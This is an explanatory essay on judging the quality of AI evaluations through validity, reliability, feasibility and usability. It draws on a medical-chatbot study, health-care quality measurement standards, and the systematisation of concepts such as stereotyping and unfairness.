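# Judging the quality of AI measurements: validity, reliability, feasibility and usability

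## What it means to measure an AI system, and the four criteria

Measuring an AI system means putting a number on what it can do or how it behaves, such as how well it reasons, how often it invents facts, or whether it treats some groups of people worse than others. Developers publish these numbers when they release a system, buyers use them to compare products, and lawmakers have begun to rely on them too. The European Union's AI Act, for example, refers to benchmarks in several key provisions (Carro, Mester and colleagues, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, 2025).

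A bad test can produce a high number, so the number needs judging. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) names four criteria for doing so. Validity is whether the number means what people take it to mean, and reliability is whether repeating the measurement would give the same number. Feasibility is whether anyone has the resources to produce it, and usability is whether decision-makers can act on it.

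### From a question to a score

Most of the systems at issue are language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. A chatbot is a language model that people use through a conversation window. Testers usually measure a language model with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MedQA, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Each question or task is an item, and each attempt at an item is a trial. Testers often run several trials per item, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

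A metric is the mathematical rule that turns answers into a number. The commonest is accuracy. Give each of the N items a mark y of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and take the average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

With 455 right answers out of 500, the score is 0.91, or 91%. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark. For free-text answers, a grader must decide whether each one is correct, usually with a rubric, a written description of what a response must contain at each grade. The grader may be a person or, increasingly, a second language model.

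The items, prompt wording, rubric, judge and metric together make up the instrument. The term comes from the social sciences, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use it for all the procedures and materials that produce a measurement, including the guidelines for human annotators. It is useful to distinguish an instrument from a benchmark, because two laboratories can use the same benchmark items with different instruments. For example, both may report a MedQA score when one showed the model five worked examples before every question and the other showed it none. That difference alone may explain a gap between their scores.

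A construct is the quality that a score is meant to measure. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), defines it as "an abstract concept not directly measurable" and gives mathematical reasoning as an example. Carro and colleagues warn that evaluators sometimes confuse the quality they care about with the metric that stands in for it. If "safe" just means "scored 91%", nobody can ask whether the test measures safety well.

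### Why a test score is not a ruler reading

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, start from about the plainest measurement there is, a person's height. Take many readings with a ruler, and each reading x is the true height h plus some error e:

$$x_n = h + e_n$$

A reading can be wrong because the ruler tilts, its marks are coarse, or the person holding it misreads them. Errors like these are random if they fall on both sides of the true value, h. Random errors cancel out, so the average approaches h as the number of readings grows. When the errors are independent, the average of a hundred readings is about ten times as precise as a single reading.

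If the ruler has a centimetre sawn off the bottom, every reading comes out a centimetre too tall, and the average settles on h + 1 however many readings are taken. This is systematic error, which statisticians also call bias. Jacobs and Wallach give a real example from dating websites, where men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Collecting more profiles doesn't correct this. AI measurements also have systematic errors that repetition doesn't remove. Truong and colleagues cite research on toxicity measures that ignored differences of culture and dialect, and so flagged speech from minority groups twice as much as other content.

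Even measuring height requires decisions, such as whether to count hair or shoes and how to measure someone who uses a wheelchair, but once people have settled those, anyone can check a reading with a second ruler. Socioeconomic status, the next example in Jacobs and Wallach, can't be observed directly. Researchers infer it from income, wealth, education or occupation, and every choice among these is an assumption about what status consists of. The observable stand-in can also be wrong. Britain's Universal Credit benefit system added up each claimant's wages over a rolling one-month window, so a person whose £1,000 monthly pay arrived on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result.

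Some properties of AI systems, such as seconds per reply and price per query, can be measured directly, like height. Ability, fairness and safety are more like socioeconomic status, because testers see only what the system does on the tasks they chose and must infer the rest. For a medical chatbot, this inference has three steps, and any of them can be wrong: from a few hundred answers to all other questions of that kind, from there to something like clinical competence, and from competence to how the chatbot responds when a frightened person types an incomplete question.

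Exams for people also rest on inference, but that inference is backed by more than a century of research on how people's answers relate to one another. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, caution against assuming that this research applies to AI. Reversing the order of the questions in a personality questionnaire makes little difference to a person's answers, yet it can change a language model's substantially. The same caution probably applies to professional exams. A pass is good evidence about a young doctor partly because the doctor has also spent years on hospital wards, whereas a chatbot can pass without any such experience.

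### The four criteria

Truong and colleagues take the four criteria from work by Delobelle and colleagues and put validity ahead of the rest. Their definitions appear below, with everyday examples added for illustration.

**Validity** is whether a metric accurately measures what its makers intend it to measure. A bathroom scale is a valid measure of weight but not of fitness, since a muscular athlete and a sedentary office worker can weigh the same. In AI, researchers have found benchmarks for the same social bias that give contradictory results, so they cannot all be measuring that bias.

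**Reliability** is the consistency of results under similar but not identical conditions. A kitchen scale that shows 480 grams for a bag of flour and 530 grams for the same bag a minute later is unreliable, whatever the bag actually weighs. The standard example in AI is prompt sensitivity, where a model's score may shift when evaluators reword or reformat a question without changing its meaning.

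**Feasibility** is whether people can carry out the measurement with the time, money, computing power and human effort they have. Asking every voter in a country about next month's election would be more accurate than any opinion poll, but it would take too much time and money. For AI, the constraint is often computing power. AI graders can mark far more answers than human readers could, but Truong and colleagues note that these graders also use up limited computing power.

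**Usability** is whether the result gives decision-makers relevant information they can act on, in a form that is open and accessible to them. A fuel gauge that showed the tank sensor's voltage could be accurate and still not help a driver decide whether to stop for fuel. Critics of AI metrics make a similar complaint, that there are too few measures of risk anyone can act on and too little clarity about which use of the system a given measure is for.

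### One medical test, four ways to fail

Suppose a health service wants to know whether a chatbot gives the public safe medical advice, and commissions a test of 500 questions. Each question describes some symptoms, and the chatbot recommends a course of action, from "look after yourself at home" to "call an ambulance". The score is the share of recommendations that a panel of doctors accepts. Small changes in the design can make the test fail any one of the four criteria while it does well on the other three.

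*Validity.* The test's makers take all 500 questions from licensing exams. The score barely moves between runs, the test costs little, and any manager can compare a percentage with a pass mark. But each exam question sets out the whole case clearly, and patients don't describe their own cases that way. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 1,298 people in Britain read medical scenarios and tried to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some had a chatbot's help, and the others used whatever means they would use at home. Given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than the group without an assigned chatbot. The models also answered 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions,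 and in several cases they scored above 80% where users succeeded less than 20% of the time. The participants were acting out scenarios rather than ill, and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are well behind today's, so the percentages should not be read as current. Even with different percentages, an exam that leaves out how patients describe their cases would be weak evidence of safe advice. The clear pass mark would also make a health service more confident in acting on that evidence.

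*Reliability.* This time the questions come from real patients' messages, and the average score over many runs does follow how often the chatbot's advice would do harm, but the marking is inconsistent. A model judge uses a rubric whose only criterion is that the advice be "reasonable". Given the same 500 saved answers twice, it accepts 455 (91%) on Monday and 425 (85%) on Tuesday. A health service that requires 90% would approve the chatbot on Monday and reject it on Tuesday. Strictly, this much noise also limits what a single run can mean, so only the average is valid. Averaging many gradings would largely fix this, but a single published run is still unreliable.

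*Feasibility.* A test could replace the written questions with 500 live conversations between patients and the chatbot, each reviewed by three doctors. At ten minutes a review, the doctors would need 250 hours, not counting the time to recruit patients. The result might be excellent, but it would apply to only one version of the chatbot, which the developer may have replaced by the time the doctors finish. Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses in each of four groups to study three models on ten scenarios. A university team can do this once, but a health service can hardly repeat it with every update.

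*Usability.* Suppose the test is valid, reliable and feasible, and it reports a "composite safety index" of 0.83. Nobody at the health service knows whether 0.83 is good enough. They also can't tell what to fix, because the index combines needless trips to hospital with missed strokes. A usable result would need a threshold, and the threshold depends on the setting. Truong and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that produces offensive content 1% of the time. That rate may be acceptable in a general-purpose assistant but a reason not to deploy the same system for mental health support.

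### Usability and reliability of what?

Both words have a second meaning that has nothing to do with measurement quality, and the literature moves between the meanings freely.

The usability of a measure is how well someone, usually a buyer or regulator rather than a patient, can use its result. It differs from the usability of a product, which is how easily people can use it. Many participants in the British experiment had trouble using the chatbot. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message left out information the chatbot needed. But the experiment itself is a fairly usable measure, because a health service can directly use the finding that people with the chatbot did no better than people without it.

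Reliability causes more confusion. Engineers define it as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given time and under given conditions. ("Item" here means a piece of equipment, not a test question.) Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission to the US standards agency, takes this definition from an international standard. In this sense, reliability is a property of the AI system. Bean and colleagues use the word this way in their title, and they found a stark case of unreliability. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

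Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to measure this property in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. They split it into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety in the sense of how bad the failures are. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. One of their metrics shows why the reliability of a system and that of a measure can come apart. For each task t, let p be the share of repeated trials that succeed; outcome consistency is then the average over all T tasks of

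$$(2p_t - 1)^2$$

which equals 1 if every task always ends the same way and 0 if every task is a coin toss. Take two chatbots and the 500-question test. Chatbot A always gets the same 350 questions right and the same 150 wrong. Chatbot B has a 70% chance on every question, every time. Both score about 70%. A's consistency is 1, and B's, over many trials, is (1.4 − 1)², or 0.16. Yet B's total hardly moves between runs, because 500 separate gambles average out to within a couple of percentage points. The test is a fairly reliable measure of accuracy, and B is a chatbot no patient should rely on.

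Some benchmarks now aim to measure how reliable AI systems are. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find easy, in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeats and variants.

A benchmark of this sort still has to be reliable as a measure, because its errors can be mistaken for faults in the system. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, observe that rankings of agents change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the choice of judge, so they want published incident rates to be tied to an exact version of the measurement procedure. The Princeton researchers found a systematic error of this kind in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with some mistakes in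 its answer key. If an agent solved one of the affected tasks correctly and was rightly confident in its answer, the benchmark scored it as overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, predictability scores rose for almost every agent, even though the agents had not changed.

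## Where the four criteria come from and what other lists include

Truong and colleagues credit the four criteria to one source, *Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom* by Delobelle, Attanasio and colleagues (2024). That paper doesn't contain the list. Its subject is measures of social bias in language technology, and its main idea is actionability, "the degree to which a measure's results enable informed action". Delobelle and colleagues ask what the makers of a bias measure have to explain before anyone can act on a result, and they name five things:

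- the motivation, meaning the need that the measure meets;
- the construct, meaning what its makers count as bias, and against whom;
- the range of possible results and the ideal one, including the scale (if it is logarithmic, equal gaps between scores do not mean equal differences in bias);
- the intended use;
- how the makers checked reliability.

Three of the four criteria have some basis here. Delobelle and colleagues discuss validity at length, using Jacobs and Wallach's vocabulary. They treat reliability as a precondition of actionability, because nobody has grounds to act on a result that changes for no good reason. Actionability covers much of what Truong and colleagues mean by usability. Feasibility is missing, as none of the five items concerns time, money, computing power or labour.

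Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) read the paper by Delobelle and colleagues the same way. In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, they reviewed the literature on judging measurement instruments and sorted each paper's requirements under seven headings. They placed the Delobelle paper under five of these, but not under scalability, the heading closest to feasibility.

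The list of four is probably Truong and colleagues' own synthesis, and the citation given for it supports only part of it. This doesn't make the criteria any worse, but it means that Delobelle and colleagues never worked out why there should be these four and no others, so the list has to be judged on its merits.

### The National Quality Forum's criteria

The closest earlier match to the four criteria is an American standard for judging measures of health-care quality, such as the share of heart-attack patients who die within 30 days. These measures can affect a hospital's reputation and income. A 2008 law requires the federal health department to contract with an outside body on performance measurement, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). The National Quality Forum, a non-profit membership organisation, did this work until Battelle took over on 27 March 2023,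 as the Forum announced in *Measuring Performance*.

The Forum's full rules are in *Measure Evaluation Criteria and Guidance for Evaluating Measures for Endorsement* (2021). Reviewers applied the criteria in order and stopped evaluating a measure if it failed a must-pass criterion.

The first criterion was importance, which had two parts, and a measure had to pass both. Developers had to show evidence that what they were measuring affects health. For a measure of how many heart patients receive a certain drug, they needed studies linking the drug to fewer deaths or heart attacks. Reviewers graded the number of studies (five or more was high, two to four moderate, one low) as well as their quality and consistency. Developers also had to show a performance gap, meaning that providers differed from one another or did worse overall than they could.

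Next came scientific acceptability, the Forum's name for reliability and validity together, and a measure had to pass on both. Reliability required a specification precise enough for every hospital to compute the number in the same way, and tests showing that the data were repeatable or the score precise. Validity had six parts:

- Tests had to show that the data were correct or that the score reflected the quality of care.
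- Clinical evidence had to support any exclusion of patients.
- Outcome measures needed an adjustment for patients' condition when care began, or a reason for doing without one.
- Scores had to reveal differences large enough to matter, or else poor performance across the board.
- Different data sources had to give comparable results.
- Missing data must not bias the score.

Composites, which merge several measures into one number, also needed a stated reason for combining the parts, and weights consistent with that reason. The "composite safety index" of 0.83 in the medical example would have had trouble meeting these requirements unless its makers could explain why needless hospital trips and missed strokes belong in one number.

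A measure did not have to pass the feasibility criterion. This criterion covered whether providers already generate the data during care, whether the data are in electronic records or soon could be, and whether the collection plan would work in practice, given licence fees and patient confidentiality.

The Forum split its last main criterion, usability and use, in two. Use meant that somebody had applied the results in public reporting, payment or a similar programme within three years of endorsement, and that the results were public within six. Measured providers also had to receive their results and have a chance to comment. A measure had to pass on use when it came up for renewal. Usability meant that care was improving and that the measure's benefits outweighed any unintended harm. The Forum did not require measures to pass on usability, because data may not show a real improvement and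 evidence of unintended harm is often unavailable.

If a measure met these criteria, its developers then had to align its definitions with those of related measures or justify the differences. They also had to show that it was better than any directly competing measure or justify the duplication.

For most of the sub-criteria, reviewers chose among four ratings. "High", "moderate" and "low" showed how confident they were that the measure met the requirement, while "insufficient" meant that the developers had not supplied enough information to judge. The distinction between "low" and "insufficient" would also be useful in evaluating AI. In the medical example, the inconsistent model judge would receive a "low" rating for reliability. If a vendor ran the judge once and published a score of 91%, the rating would be "insufficient", but a buyer who saw only the score could easily mistake the missing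 evidence for a lack of problems.

The Forum repeatedly changed the boundaries between its criteria. In the *Measure Evaluation Criteria and Guidance Summary Tables*, which applied to projects beginning after January 2011, usability meant that the intended audiences could understand a result and find it useful for decisions. Truong and colleagues define it almost the same way. The *Measure Evaluation Criteria* (2012) renamed the criterion "Usability and Use" and assessed whether people were using the results, or could use them, to hold providers to account and improve care. CMS now lists importance, scientific acceptability, feasibility, and usability and use, plus equity, which is optional for now.

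The resemblance to the AI list is strong, but it isn't evidence that one list came from the other. Truong and colleagues cite Delobelle and colleagues, who draw on research into fairness, measurement and AI auditing. The lists may be similar because people who need a number to make a decision face the same difficulties wherever they work.

### Lists from medicine, language testing and AI

OMERACT, an international group that works out what clinical trials in rheumatology should measure, uses a shorter list. Its filter, which Maarten Boers and colleagues published in 1998, has three criteria: truth, discrimination and feasibility. Truth means that a measure captures what it should, without bias. Discrimination means that it can distinguish the situations that matter, such as two groups of patients, or the same patients before and after treatment, so it includes both reliability and sensitivity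 to change. Feasibility means that people can apply the measure easily, given limits of time, money and interpretability.

Lyle Bachman and Adrian Palmer, in the textbook *Language Testing in Practice* (1996), start from the usefulness of a test and divide it into six qualities. Reliability and construct validity are the familiar ones. Authenticity is how closely the test's tasks resemble the language tasks people face outside it, and interactiveness is how far a task engages the test-taker's own knowledge and skills. Impact is the test's effect on people and institutions. The sixth quality, practicality, is a ratio:

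$$\text{practicality} = \frac{\text{available resources}}{\text{required resources}}$$

A value below 1 means the test can't go ahead as designed. The live-conversation test in the medical example needed 250 hours of doctors' time, so a health service with 100 hours to spare would have a value of 0.4. Bachman and Palmer advise designers to maximise overall usefulness rather than any single quality, and say the right balance depends on the situation. Cees van der Vleuten, writing about medical exams in the same year, went further and multiplied the qualities together.

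Pragmatic measurement began from a different complaint, that clinics were not using many carefully validated measures. In *Pragmatic Measures* (2013), Russell Glasgow and William Riley wanted measures that matter to patients and clinicians as well as researchers, put little burden on respondents and staff, lead to action, and detect change. Their list also included psychometric strength, which covers validity and reliability, but they did not consider it sufficient. Harvey and colleagues draw practical advice for AI from this tradition. For example, they say that makers of an instrument should publish the distribution of its scores on known datasets, so that someone who gets a score of 0.3 can compare it with those results.

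Harvey and colleagues' own list has seven desiderata. Validity and reliability have roughly their usual meanings. Specificity means that an instrument fits the system, its uses and its setting. Extensibility means that people can adapt it to other systems, uses and settings, and scalability means that it can handle a growing workload. Interpretability and actionability mean that the people concerned can understand the measurements and act on them.

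The team drew up these headings largely from experience, then sorted passages from published papers under them, and every passage fitted. Because the headings came first, the sorting was more likely to confirm the list than to contradict it. The sorting is better evidence of what researchers pay attention to. Of the 15 papers in the sorted lists, 14 mention validity, 12 reliability, five specificity, five interpretability, four scalability and three extensibility. Only the paper by Delobelle and colleagues mentions actionability.

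The table below sorts each list under the four criteria. Some placements are debatable. "Intended use", for instance, could equally go under validity, and extensibility could go under feasibility if adapting an old instrument takes fewer resources than building a new one.

| List | Validity | Reliability | Feasibility | Usability | No clear place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delobelle and colleagues | construct | reliability | none | range and ideal result; intended use | motivation |
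| National Quality Forum (2021) | validity | reliability | feasibility | usability and use | importance; comparison with rival measures |
| OMERACT | truth | discrimination (repeatability) | feasibility (time, money) | feasibility (interpretability) | discrimination (sensitivity to change) |
| Bachman and Palmer | construct validity; authenticity; interactiveness | reliability | practicality | impact (in part) | impact (in part) |
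| Glasgow and Riley | psychometric strength | psychometric strength | low burden | actionability | importance to stakeholders; sensitivity to change |
| Harvey and colleagues | validity; specificity | reliability | scalability | interpretability; actionability | extensibility |

### Are four criteria enough?

Importance has three entries in the last column, if Delobelle and colleagues' "motivation" counts. Usability could cover part of it, since a result nobody needs will not inform any decision, but it does not rule out trivial measures. A test of whether a chatbot writes dates in the right format could be valid, repeatable and cheap, and a manager could act on the result, yet the money would have been better spent on finding missed strokes. An older American list, NQMC's *Desirable Attributes of a Quality Measure*, makes importance one of its three main headings, alongside scientific soundness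 and feasibility, and has no main heading for usability. Truong and colleagues also see the problem, but they discuss it separately from the four criteria. They argue that evaluators now choose ad hoc which fairness concerns to measure, and that this can waste resources and create a false sense of security.

A measure can also become less important over time. The National Quality Forum called a measure "topped out" when providers had little room left to improve, and would then keep it only on a reserve list. CMS explains that under the current process, a measure can lose its endorsement when no meaningful gap in care remains or when results have stopped changing. A benchmark on which every new model scores 99% has a similar problem. The Forum made an exception for measures of deaths and other serious harms, because nobody knows how low those rates can go. The same exception makes sense for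 AI, where a test for a rare but catastrophic failure may be worth repeating for years even if every system passes.

Importance falls outside the four criteria, which are for judging a number that somebody already has a reason to want. Whether something is important enough to measure is mostly a question to settle before anyone builds a test.

The next candidate is sensitivity to change, which is whether a score changes when the thing it measures changes. The Canadian Rheumatology Association's *How to develop a quality measure* (2025) calls it responsiveness and lists it beside validity and reliability. Checking reliability alone is not enough, because a test on which every system gets full marks gives the same score every time and so looks perfectly reliable. Humanity's First Exam has a milder version of this problem, since the best models come so close to full marks on a single try that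 a better one could hardly stand out. The stricter rule, which requires a model to be right every time, leaves room to detect improvement.

The ability to detect change fits better under validity. If a health service wants to know whether an update has made its chatbot safer, a score that can't show an improvement isn't valid for that purpose. The Forum in effect took this view when it put the detection of meaningful differences under validity. In its 2012 criteria, it also warned about differences that are real but too small to matter. With enough patients, the difference between 74% and 75% of them receiving advice on giving up smoking can be statistically significant but clinically unimportant.

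Whether a list needs a separate criterion for fit to a specific context depends on how it defines validity. For Truong and colleagues, a metric is valid if it measures what its makers intend. By that definition, a benchmark of American stereotypes could be valid and still give an Indian bank little information about its loan assistant, because its makers did not design it for that use. The bank would need a further criterion, such as Harvey and colleagues' specificity. But if validity also covers how people use a measurement, the benchmark is not valid for the bank, and specificity is not a separate criterion.

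The wider definition is better, since buyers often use benchmarks in ways their makers did not foresee. There is still a practical case for a separate heading, because the makers can gather evidence on whether a test captures stereotyping, but the buyer knows the setting. A buyer who reads that a benchmark is "validated" may not think to check whether it fits that setting. All 12 practitioners Harvey and colleagues interviewed had turned down public instruments because they did not fit.

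Resistance to gaming is the hardest candidate to place. In its draft report *Quality Measures Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) Methods* (2025), which covers health-care measures that rely on AI, the National Quality Forum defines gaming as manipulation of the input data by the organisations being measured to get the best possible scores. An AI developer can do something similar by training a model on a benchmark's questions. One can call this a loss of validity, because the score no longer reflects the model's ability. Delobelle and colleagues also treat a related problem as a matter of validity. They discuss the unintended effects of optimising models towards a bias measure under consequential validity, which concerns the consequences of using a measurement.

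The objection is that developers usually collect evidence of validity before anyone's income or reputation depends on the score, and gaming becomes a problem only afterwards. A benchmark can pass every check on the day of its release and mean very little a year later, even if its questions stay the same. Health care has not settled where to classify this kind of problem either. The Forum put unintended consequences under feasibility in its 2011 tables and under usability and use in 2012, while its 2025 draft makes resistance to gaming part of a measure's design.

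It probably makes most sense to keep gaming under validity, but to date every validity claim and check it again once rewards depend on the score. The Forum considered a measure only if someone had taken responsibility for updating it at least every three years. Three years is far too long for an AI benchmark, because its questions can end up in the next model's training data.

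## From a vague concept to a score

To check whether a benchmark measures safety, reasoning or fairness, researchers first have to decide what the term means, and each of these terms has many meanings. Political scientists have the same problem with "democracy", and AI researchers have borrowed their method for turning such a concept into a score. The method separates disagreements about what the concept means from disagreements about how to measure it.

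### Four levels between a word and a number

The method comes from Robert Adcock and David Collier's article *Measurement Validity* (2001), which distinguishes four levels. The background concept is the whole range of meanings people attach to a word. The systematised concept is the explicit definition a researcher picks from that range. Indicators are the procedures for scoring cases by that definition, and scores are the results.

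One of Adcock and Collier's examples is Mexico before 2000, the year its dominant party lost the presidency. Suppose an index gives the country 5 out of 10 for democracy. A critic who thinks the scorers overlooked electoral fraud is disputing the measurement, and evidence can settle that. Another critic may dispute the concept itself, objecting that Joseph Schumpeter's definition of democracy covers only the procedure for choosing a government and leaves out social and economic outcomes. Checking the scores would not resolve that objection.

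Researchers can also revise a definition after seeing the scores it produces. Some Latin American governments rated highly on procedural definitions of democracy because they held fairly free elections, although the military still controlled whole areas of policy. Scholars therefore added the condition that an elected government must actually have the power to rule.

Jacobs and Wallach brought the core of this to computing with a simpler division between a construct and its operationalisation. They argue that many harms blamed on automated systems come from a mismatch between the two. For example, American health-care providers used software to choose patients for extra care. Its designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs but had it predict future costs instead. Black patients had less access to care than white patients with the same needs, so less had been spent on them,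 and in one system they made up only 18% of those selected.

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) describes every measurement task as measuring an amount of a concept in instances from a population, and argues that evaluators should define all four, not only the concept. Its example is an imagined search engine, ChatSearch, whose makers want to know the prevalence (amount) of stereotyping (concept) in its responses (instances) during typical use (population). Even "response" needs defining, because an answer such as "Yes, they usually are" can be recognized as stereotyping only when read with the question.

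Wallach and colleagues name the steps that connect the levels: systematise, operationalise, apply and interrogate. In their version, the third level is the instrument, and an indicator is a variable within the definition.

### The steps, and what can go wrong

Their running example is a team that wants to know how much text demeaning social groups a chatbot produces. To systematise this, the team first chooses the groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It then needs a definition. A common one, which includes text that threatens people's "sense of security or dignity", is still too open, so the team searches the research literature for patterns that one can observe in text, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Each pattern becomes an indicator, a count of how often it occurs in one reply. If c is the count of pattern j in reply i, the amount of demeaning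 text in that reply is

$$D_i = \sum_{j} c_{ij}$$

The list of patterns may be incomplete. A colleague might notice that it leaves out slurs, and people with disabilities might point out that it leaves out calling them "inspirational", an omission Wallach and colleagues encountered in their own work in industry. The formula can also be wrong. An unweighted sum counts a comparison with vermin the same as a mildly patronising remark, and that choice needs to be justified.

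To operationalise the definition, the team decides who or what will do the counting. Sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups know from experience what demeans them, and crowdworkers cost less but need more training. Whoever does it needs guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a pilot to expose disagreements. A mistake at this step can be as simple as a bug that leaves one pattern out of the total. The health-care software also went wrong here, because it used cost to measure "need", which was a reasonable concept but one that cost measured poorly.

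Applying the instrument requires a sample that represents some population. ChatSearch's makers already have results from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad output. Suppose 2% of real queries are provocations, and the system stereotypes in 10% of its replies to those and 0.1% of its replies to the rest. The prevalence across real queries is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%. A test set in which half the queries are provocations would give about 5%, which is about 17 times too high. Statisticians can correct for this by reweighting the results, but only if the team has said which population it means.

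A system with no users yet is harder to sample. Replaying questions people asked another chatbot is a poor substitute, because their follow-up questions depend on that chatbot's answers. Teams increasingly simulate users instead, and then have to show that the simulated users behave like real ones.

Interrogation means looking for evidence that the scores mean what people take them to mean. Separating the levels helps locate faults. If human annotators and a trained classifier count the same patterns in the same replies and reach very different totals, at least one instrument is faulty. If the classifier works from a different definition, the gap could come from the definitions, the instruments or both. Many teams check an instrument only against a dataset that people have already labelled. If those people had no clear definition, agreement shows only that the instrument reproduces their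 guesses.

For Adcock and Collier, validity concerns only the link between the scores and the systematised concept, and the choice of concept is a separate argument. Wallach and colleagues also question how the concept is defined. Their broader approach suits AI better, because a buyer who trusts the word "validated" is unlikely to check the definition.

### When nobody defines the concept

Wallach and colleagues think machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) describes two versions of this habit. Some benchmarks are published without stating what concept they measure, as if the scores needed no explanation. Others use labels borrowed from model development, such as "reasoning" or "helpfulness", as if their meaning were obvious.

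We can't judge how well a score measures a concept until we've specified the concept. The background concept isn't enough, because it has several meanings and the answer would differ for each. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) uses the example of mathematical ability. A software engineer may want to know how accurate a model will be in a particular application, while a cognitive scientist may want to know how its abilities resemble a person's. If the model reaches correct answers by a method that no human would use, a benchmark that marks only final answers may still be useful to the engineer, but it will mislead the scientist.

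Vague concepts make benchmarks harder to use and to test. Seven of the 12 practitioners whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed said they had been unable to use instruments because the concepts were not clearly defined or had no link to existing theory. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines whether 56 benchmarks correlate as their labels would suggest, and reports that vague concepts limited parts of the analysis. A weak correlation between two "reasoning" tests could mean that one of them is bad, or that they were meant to measure different things.

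Measurements of stereotyping can depend heavily on how a stereotype is defined. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks, gave crowdworkers only high-level definitions, so each worker had to decide, for instance, whether a factually true generalisation counts as a stereotype.

Some definitions of stereotyping cover mainly negative statements. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, also include positive and neutral ones, such as the "model minority" myth about Asian Americans. Suppose two chatbots each write 1,000 replies. Chatbot A makes 10 hostile generalisations about social groups and 40 flattering ones, while chatbot B makes 15 hostile and 5 flattering ones. A looks better on a test that counts only negative statements (10 against 15), but B looks better on a test that counts every generalisation (50 against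 20). Both tests could be flawless and carry the label "stereotyping". Corvi and colleagues' definition would give a third result, because it also requires a statement to treat the trait it attributes to a group as a mark of really belonging to that group.

### Unfairness, worked through

Truong and colleagues systematise unfairness, which has more rival meanings than most concepts. They start from a principle in political philosophy, Fair Equality of Chances. It grew out of economic models of equal opportunity, in which people's circumstances should make no difference to what they get but their effort may. The newer principle replaces effort with anything that can justify a difference, including need, rights and merit. Evaluators have to answer three questions about a system:

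- What harm or benefit do its outputs bring?
- Which factors are morally arbitrary, so that they should make no difference to that harm or benefit?
- Which factors are morally decisive, so that they justify a difference?

No factor can be both arbitrary and decisive in the same setting. Write b for the harm or benefit, s for a group defined by arbitrary factors, and d for a level of desert, which sums up the decisive factors. (Desert implies no praise. A sicker patient "deserves" faster help only in the sense that need justifies it.) A system h meets the principle if, for every level d and every pair of groups s and s′,

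$$F^h(b \mid s, d) = F^h(b \mid s', d)$$

Equal averages are not enough to meet the condition, because F is the whole distribution of benefit. If one group always gets mediocre advice, while another gets excellent advice half the time and useless advice the other half, their averages may match but their distributions differ.

Suppose a health service's chatbot can offer patients a same-day appointment. The appointment is the benefit, urgency is decisive, and fluency in English is arbitrary. Truong and colleagues accept that fluency might affect access to language-specific services, but say it should not be a barrier to essential functions. Suppose also that 20% of fluent patients and 40% of less fluent patients have urgent problems. The table shows the share of patients offered an appointment by each of two imaginary chatbots.

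| Chatbot and patients | Urgent cases | Routine cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, fluent | 90% | 10% | 26% |
| A, less fluent | 90% | 10% | 42% |
| B, fluent | 90% | 10% | 26% |
| B, less fluent | 50% | 10% | 26% |

Under the condition, A is fair and B is unfair, the opposite of what a reader would conclude from the last column alone. A treats equally urgent patients alike, and its totals differ because more of the less fluent patients are urgent cases. B's totals match only because it turns away half of the less fluent patients who need help at once.

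Truong and colleagues use the three questions to examine existing metrics, including Counterfactual Sentiment Bias, which Huang and colleagues published in 2020. A tester gives a language model two prompts that differ in one detail, for example "My friend is a baker and we..." and the same prompt with "accountant". The model completes each prompt many times. A second model rates how positive each completion is, so a cheerful one might get 0.97 and a gloomy one 0.17. The metric is the distance between the two sets of ratings.

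In this metric the benefit is positive sentiment, the arbitrary factors are gender, country of origin and occupation, and there are no decisive factors. With d gone, the condition shrinks to

$$F^h(b \mid s) = F^h(b \mid s')$$

which requires the model to write equally positively about every job. But jobs differ in pay, hours and working conditions, and a gloomier description may simply be accurate. A developer could improve the score by training a model to describe night shifts in an abattoir as cheerfully as afternoons in a bakery. It would be better to hold the job and its conditions constant and vary only gender or nationality.

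Positive sentiment is also a doubtful choice of benefit, because patronising praise counts as positive. It is unclear why the metric covers these ten countries, and readers can't see any of these problems from the final number.

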